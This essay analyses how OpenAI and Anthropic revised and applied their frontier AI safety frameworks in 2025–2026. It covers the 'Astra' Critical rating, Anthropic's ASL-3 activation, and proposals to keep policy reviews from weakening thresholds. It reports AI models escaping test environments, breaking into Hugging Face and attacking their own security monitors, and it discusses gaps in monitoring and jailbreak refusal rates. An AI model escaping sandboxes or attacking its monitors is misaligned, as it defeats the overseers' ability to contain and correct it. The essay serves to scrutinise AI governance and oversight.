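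OpenAI's first annual review under the 2025 version was due by mid-April 2026. It may have taken place and led to no change, which the wording allows. On 18 August, four months after the deadline, the company announced a rewrite. Most of the document still dated from 2023 at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new practices as still in progress. Between 7 October and 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page carried an update to the Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, but no new framework.

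OpenAI changed its practices faster than it updated its written policy. In August, it reported that it had paused some training, isolated risky work from the internet, and begun monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. Protections can be current even when the policy is outdated, but outsiders can't hold the company to the newer measures, which it could withdraw as quickly as it introduced them.

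A company can relax a rule while reviewing it, as Anthropic did with its testing schedule. The 2023 policy required new capability tests every three months. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic volunteered that it had finished the latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay hardly mattered, and Anthropic gave a good reason for the change: the short interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. But if a company lengthens a deadline each time it misses one, the deadline will soon stop constraining it.

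### Keeping a review from becoming a retreat

A threshold becomes outdated if nobody revises it, as is happening with OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. But a company can also use a revision to weaken the threshold, and a company close to crossing it has a strong incentive to do that. Several safeguards might let a company correct its policy without making the policy too easy to weaken.

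The easiest step is to publish the old and new texts side by side. OpenAI's 2025 revision came with a list of twelve key changes, which its own staff had chosen and worded. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the list didn't mention that the company no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned models, meaning versions given extra training for a particular purpose. A marked-up comparison would have shown this change to anyone who read it.

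Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons, but in May 2026 its policy page offered them for only four of its seven revisions. The two largest, versions 2.0 and 3.0, were among the three without one. A practical reason is that almost every line of a complete rewrite would be marked. For a rewrite, it would be much more useful to list each old duty in a table and show whether the company has kept, changed or dropped it.

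Publishing reasons is a weaker check. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had stopped tracking persuasion because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a societal response did not let OpenAI "off the hook". He pointed out that the old Critical level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Publishing the reason let critics respond to a specific claim, but OpenAI had already made the change and had no duty to reply.

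Outside comment would help more if it came before a policy took effect. Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI research five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, because readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a very different threshold, since researchers can become twice as productive without progress becoming twice as fast. Thirty days of public comment on a draft would probably have caught the problem. Comment is less likely to stop a change that the company has already decided it needs, particularly if the company doesn't have to respond to the comments.

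Delaying when a change takes effect would help more. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, and the company activated ASL-3 eight days later. The revision removed the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this. It also argued that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a general way around the model's filters than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but with a 90-day delay, Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard in May or admit publicly that it did not.

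A company could combine the delay with a fixed calendar, tightening its policy at any time but loosening it only at the annual review. This would limit the opportunities to weaken a threshold. Companies can already loosen their policies on any day of the year, so an annual review adds little to the risk that they will. Correcting urgent errors would require an exception, which an outside body such as Anthropic's trustees should have to approve.

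Anthropic says it will try not to make the safety goals in its roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and its Risk Reports must discuss any changed or missed goals. Extending both rules to the thresholds would take very little work.

### A stricter default

The remaining safeguard is to make the rule tighten if the review doesn't happen. American hazardous waste law is a good test of this. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set treatment standards for hundreds of kinds of waste by a series of dates. Under a provision lawyers called a hammer, if the agency missed the last date, in May 1990, companies could no longer put wastes that still had no standard in landfills or other land disposal sites.

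The EPA had a poor record with ordinary deadlines. A 1985 study found that it had met only about 14 per cent of those Congress had set. But it issued the last waste standards on the day they were due. The companies that produced the waste had good reason to want the standards finished, because the alternative was a ban. Even with the threat of a ban, the agency gave extensions of up to two years where the country lacked enough treatment plants.

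An AI developer could write a similar default into its policy. Each threshold would have an annual review date. If the company had not published the review within 30 days of that date, it would treat any new model as having reached High until the review was out. The launch team would then press for the review to be finished, and a company that forgot the review would err towards caution.

The policy would have to define what counts as a review. Otherwise, a one-page notice would be enough, as it is for the president. A reasonable minimum would be the newest model's results under both the old and the new wording, the reasons for each change, and the name of the person who approved the changes. An outside evaluator could confirm that a review included all of these without having to agree with its content.

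The default should also be moderate. If a company had to halt all development because a document was late, its board would probably delete the clause the first time it applied. Treating a model as High mostly means using safeguards the company already has for other models, so the company could tolerate the default for a few weeks.

Unlike the EPA, an AI company could repeal its own hammer. Writing the default into the company's policy would still help, because the board would have to remove it openly. Writing it into law would be stronger. California already requires an annual review, so legislators would only have to add what happens when a developer fails to hold one.

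## What happened when long-uncrossed thresholds were reached

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. Each company acted before releasing its model and told the public. Anthropic had written most of its response in advance, but OpenAI wrote much of its response after Astra reached the threshold.

### The missing standard for Critical

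Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower. A model with Critical abilities therefore needed effective safeguards before development could continue.

The April 2025 version also requires safeguards during development, but it requires a halt only until the company has written a Critical standard.

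OpenAI's 2025 framework has about six pages of example safeguards and security practices, all for the High level. For Critical, OpenAI wrote only that its approach would have to withstand malicious insiders, malicious outsiders and a misaligned model. It expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

That update does not seem to have appeared in time. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not replace the older document, and when OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September, its post still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI broke no promise, since it had only said that it expected to make an update, but it reached the threshold without the document that was supposed to specify what to do there.

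The company had prepared better for a lower threshold, called High. It published its High standard in April 2025, and in June it outlined the extra steps it was taking as its models approached High for biology. In July it declared that the threshold had been crossed.

### Twenty-five days from suspicion to clearance

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training for two weeks | A break-in at Hugging Face by models under test |
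| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new controls | Astra's test results |
| 18 August | Announced that it would change its framework, with its largest planned training run still on hold | The break-in and the Astra results |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
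| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests of the model and its safeguards |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |

After a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

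Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework requires a halt at Critical, and OpenAI did not halt development. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. It was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

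On a close reading, this probably didn't break the rule. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI was adding them. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the duty to halt never plainly applied.

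This is a serious weakness in the wording, because a company could avoid any halt by delaying the firm finding until its safeguards were ready. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI did this. It spent those weeks on harder tests, some with mixed results, and then chose the more cautious rating. But an outsider could not easily distinguish deliberate delay from genuine testing. A stricter rule would have started the halt as soon as the company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

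The timing was also awkward. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run meant for future versions of Astra, four days before it declared that Astra itself had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards. By 11 September, demand was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The executives who judged the safeguards sufficient were deciding whether to release a very valuable product.

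### The pause that followed an accident

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.

Press reports covered this pause and the Astra finding together, so readers could easily mistake the pause for the one the framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and mentioned the framework's commitment to pause at Critical. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden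 its systems. The incident seems to explain the two-week pause better than the Astra finding does, while both probably contributed to the longer hold on the largest run.

The accident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had focused on its staff's use of frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and it was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do, Constantin reported.

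According to OpenAI's later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The company had protected outsiders more thoroughly from its customers' use of the models than from its own experiments. A policy built mainly around releases is likely to leave such a gap. The framework calls for safeguards during development, but mostly for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating.

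One of OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. A single break-in does not show that a model can attack many well-defended critical systems, but the Critical rating also covers models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack. The incident is a good reason to recheck the ratings of the models involved, although it does not show on its own that OpenAI missed an earlier crossing.

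### How each link held at OpenAI

Testing detected the danger from Astra during development, when OpenAI could still protect the model and delay its release. Several of the older tests had stopped being useful, but testing still worked because experts also used the model to attack real software.

The decision was quick, but outsiders know little about who made it. Neither the August announcement nor the September one mentions the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, but the public cannot. The company's leaders can also decide without the group.

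Whether the testing team still existed is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI broke up the team weeks before the most serious crossing in the framework's history. The company still caught the crossing, so either the team survived in some form or others did its work.

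The response is harder to assess. OpenAI did add protections, and it published evidence for them. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

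1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and other filters and account checks back up the refusals. But it does show why a percentage means little until the company has said how high it must be. The 2025 framework calls for an efficacy threshold, or minimum level of performance, for each safeguard. OpenAI published the refusal rate in its September post without a threshold.

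OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in that post. If there were 100, the rule of three would put the highest rate compatible with Astra's result at about 3 per cent, which could still mean many attempts in a company that runs agents all day. Because the test is modelled on a past incident, it may also be of little use in predicting the next one.

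OpenAI came closest to setting a Critical standard in the same post, where it wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" people from using Astra to attack well-defended critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible, but they include no number, deadline or test, so an outside auditor would struggle to find that a company had failed to meet them.

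### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

Anthropic faced the same sort of uncertainty in May 2025. In one trial, participants who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic released the model on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model.

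The safeguards were ready, which made the decision much easier. Suppose a company loses 1 unit by activating safeguards, whether or not the model needs them, and 20 by missing a real crossing. Activating them is worthwhile if the chance of a crossing is above 1 in 20. If the safeguards aren't ready and the company must instead delay the model, losing 10, the chance has to be above 1 in 2. An unprepared company therefore has a reason to wait for much stronger evidence, even if it cares just as much about the danger.

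Anthropic had spent much of the twenty months since announcing the ASL-3 standard preparing to meet it. For Opus 4, it used filters to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also required two people to authorise access to the model's weights and limited how fast data could leave the computers holding them. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

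But the revision of 14 May, eight days before the announcement, had dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic described the change as minor, saying that few employees could steal the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected the day after the activation. Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but wrote that Anthropic had quietly lowered its security standard at the last minute in order to meet it. People outside the company did not know how many employees had the relevant access, but Greenblatt suspected it might be a large share of the technical staff. Greenblatt also argued that a company that can't stop its own employees from stealing a model may not be able to stop criminals either, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's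 account.

That second argument is stronger. ASL-3 was still supposed to stop criminal groups, and Anthropic's point about honest employees does little to address the risk of stolen passwords. Requiring two people to approve access reduces that risk, because an attacker would need to take over two accounts. How much the change weakened security depends mostly on how many people had access, so Anthropic could have settled much of the dispute by publishing a rough count.

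Anthropic's detection and decision steps worked well. It made a real response on time, but it had removed a requirement just before that requirement would have applied. Greenblatt could identify exactly what Anthropic had removed because the old standard was public. Nobody could make the same complaint about OpenAI in 2026, because OpenAI had no published Critical standard to weaken. A company that publishes its requirements early is easier to criticise, so the louder complaints about Anthropic don't show that it had prepared less.

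### Did the tripwires work?

There is a good case that OpenAI and Anthropic took their thresholds seriously. About a day after concluding internally that one of its products might be dangerous, OpenAI said so publicly. It held back its largest planned training run for weeks and accepted new monitoring that used a lot of computing power. It said the work on its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic accepted stricter safeguards before it was sure it needed them. Both companies spoke up when they could easily have kept quiet, and both acted even though their results were ambiguous.

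The framework also seems to have caused some steps that the accident alone would not have. After the break-in, OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and tests in which any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. After the finding on 7 August, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest isolation rules to work involving Astra. These additions are probably the best measure of what the tripwire achieved. They are useful but much smaller than the whole summer's effort.

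Critics can reply that a company with a tripwire is supposed to decide its response beforehand, when it has less to lose. OpenAI decided its response while it was preparing a launch. Outsiders tested the model and attacked its safeguards, but OpenAI judged what the results meant and whether its response was enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Anthropic was also judging its own safeguards when it maintained that they prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

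OpenAI could fairly answer that a Critical standard written in 2023 would have been poor, because it could not have known then how agents would behave inside its research systems, or that detectors could read a model's internal activity at every step, as its new monitoring does. But it had expected since April 2025 to write the update, and it could have published a draft with pass marks after rating a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026, six months before the Astra finding. It could then have revised the technical details in August.

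On balance, the critics are right about the response. The two tripwires worked well as alarms, because they made the companies look for dangerous abilities and gave them a public reason to act. OpenAI's worked much less well as a commitment. An outsider who read the framework in July 2026 could not have predicted what the company would do in August, or known afterwards whether it had done enough. Anthropic's response was far easier to predict, apart from the change in the last week.

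Both companies could also add protections and release their models within weeks, so neither crossing tested whether a company would give up a model for a year. OpenAI's other Critical thresholds, for biology and self-improvement, could easily require that.

### The September pause and the unfinished framework

OpenAI's second training pause came nineteen days after it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. After an agent got online on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The escape shows that OpenAI's research systems still had weaknesses after a summer of hardening, including the automatic stop that failed. It doesn't prove the September finding wrong, because that finding was about Astra.

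In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training across several of its most advanced models, both times after a model had escaped. When a capability test crossed a threshold, it paused only some of the work on one model and held back certain larger runs. A test score leaves more room for interpretation than an accident does. OpenAI has since automated part of its response to accidents. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

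On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI also delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although no threshold required it to. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the new version's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is good evidence that the company will make some sacrifice for safety, but outsiders don't know where the bar was or how far below it the model fell.

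On the same day, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, a model and its safeguards had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release.

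These practices could fill much of the gap at Critical. In a safety case, the company has to state what it is claiming and what evidence supports it, which is more than it provided in the September post. A review before employees use a model can also catch dangers that appear before release. But OpenAI has described the new rules in a series of posts, so readers have to piece together what it now requires of a Critical model.

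OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, nearly four months after announcing it. In November, it rated two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity, the level for which it had no written standard.

EconoTimes reported on 18 November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments. California wants a court to order safeguards, so a judge could end up setting requirements that OpenAI had expected to set for itself.
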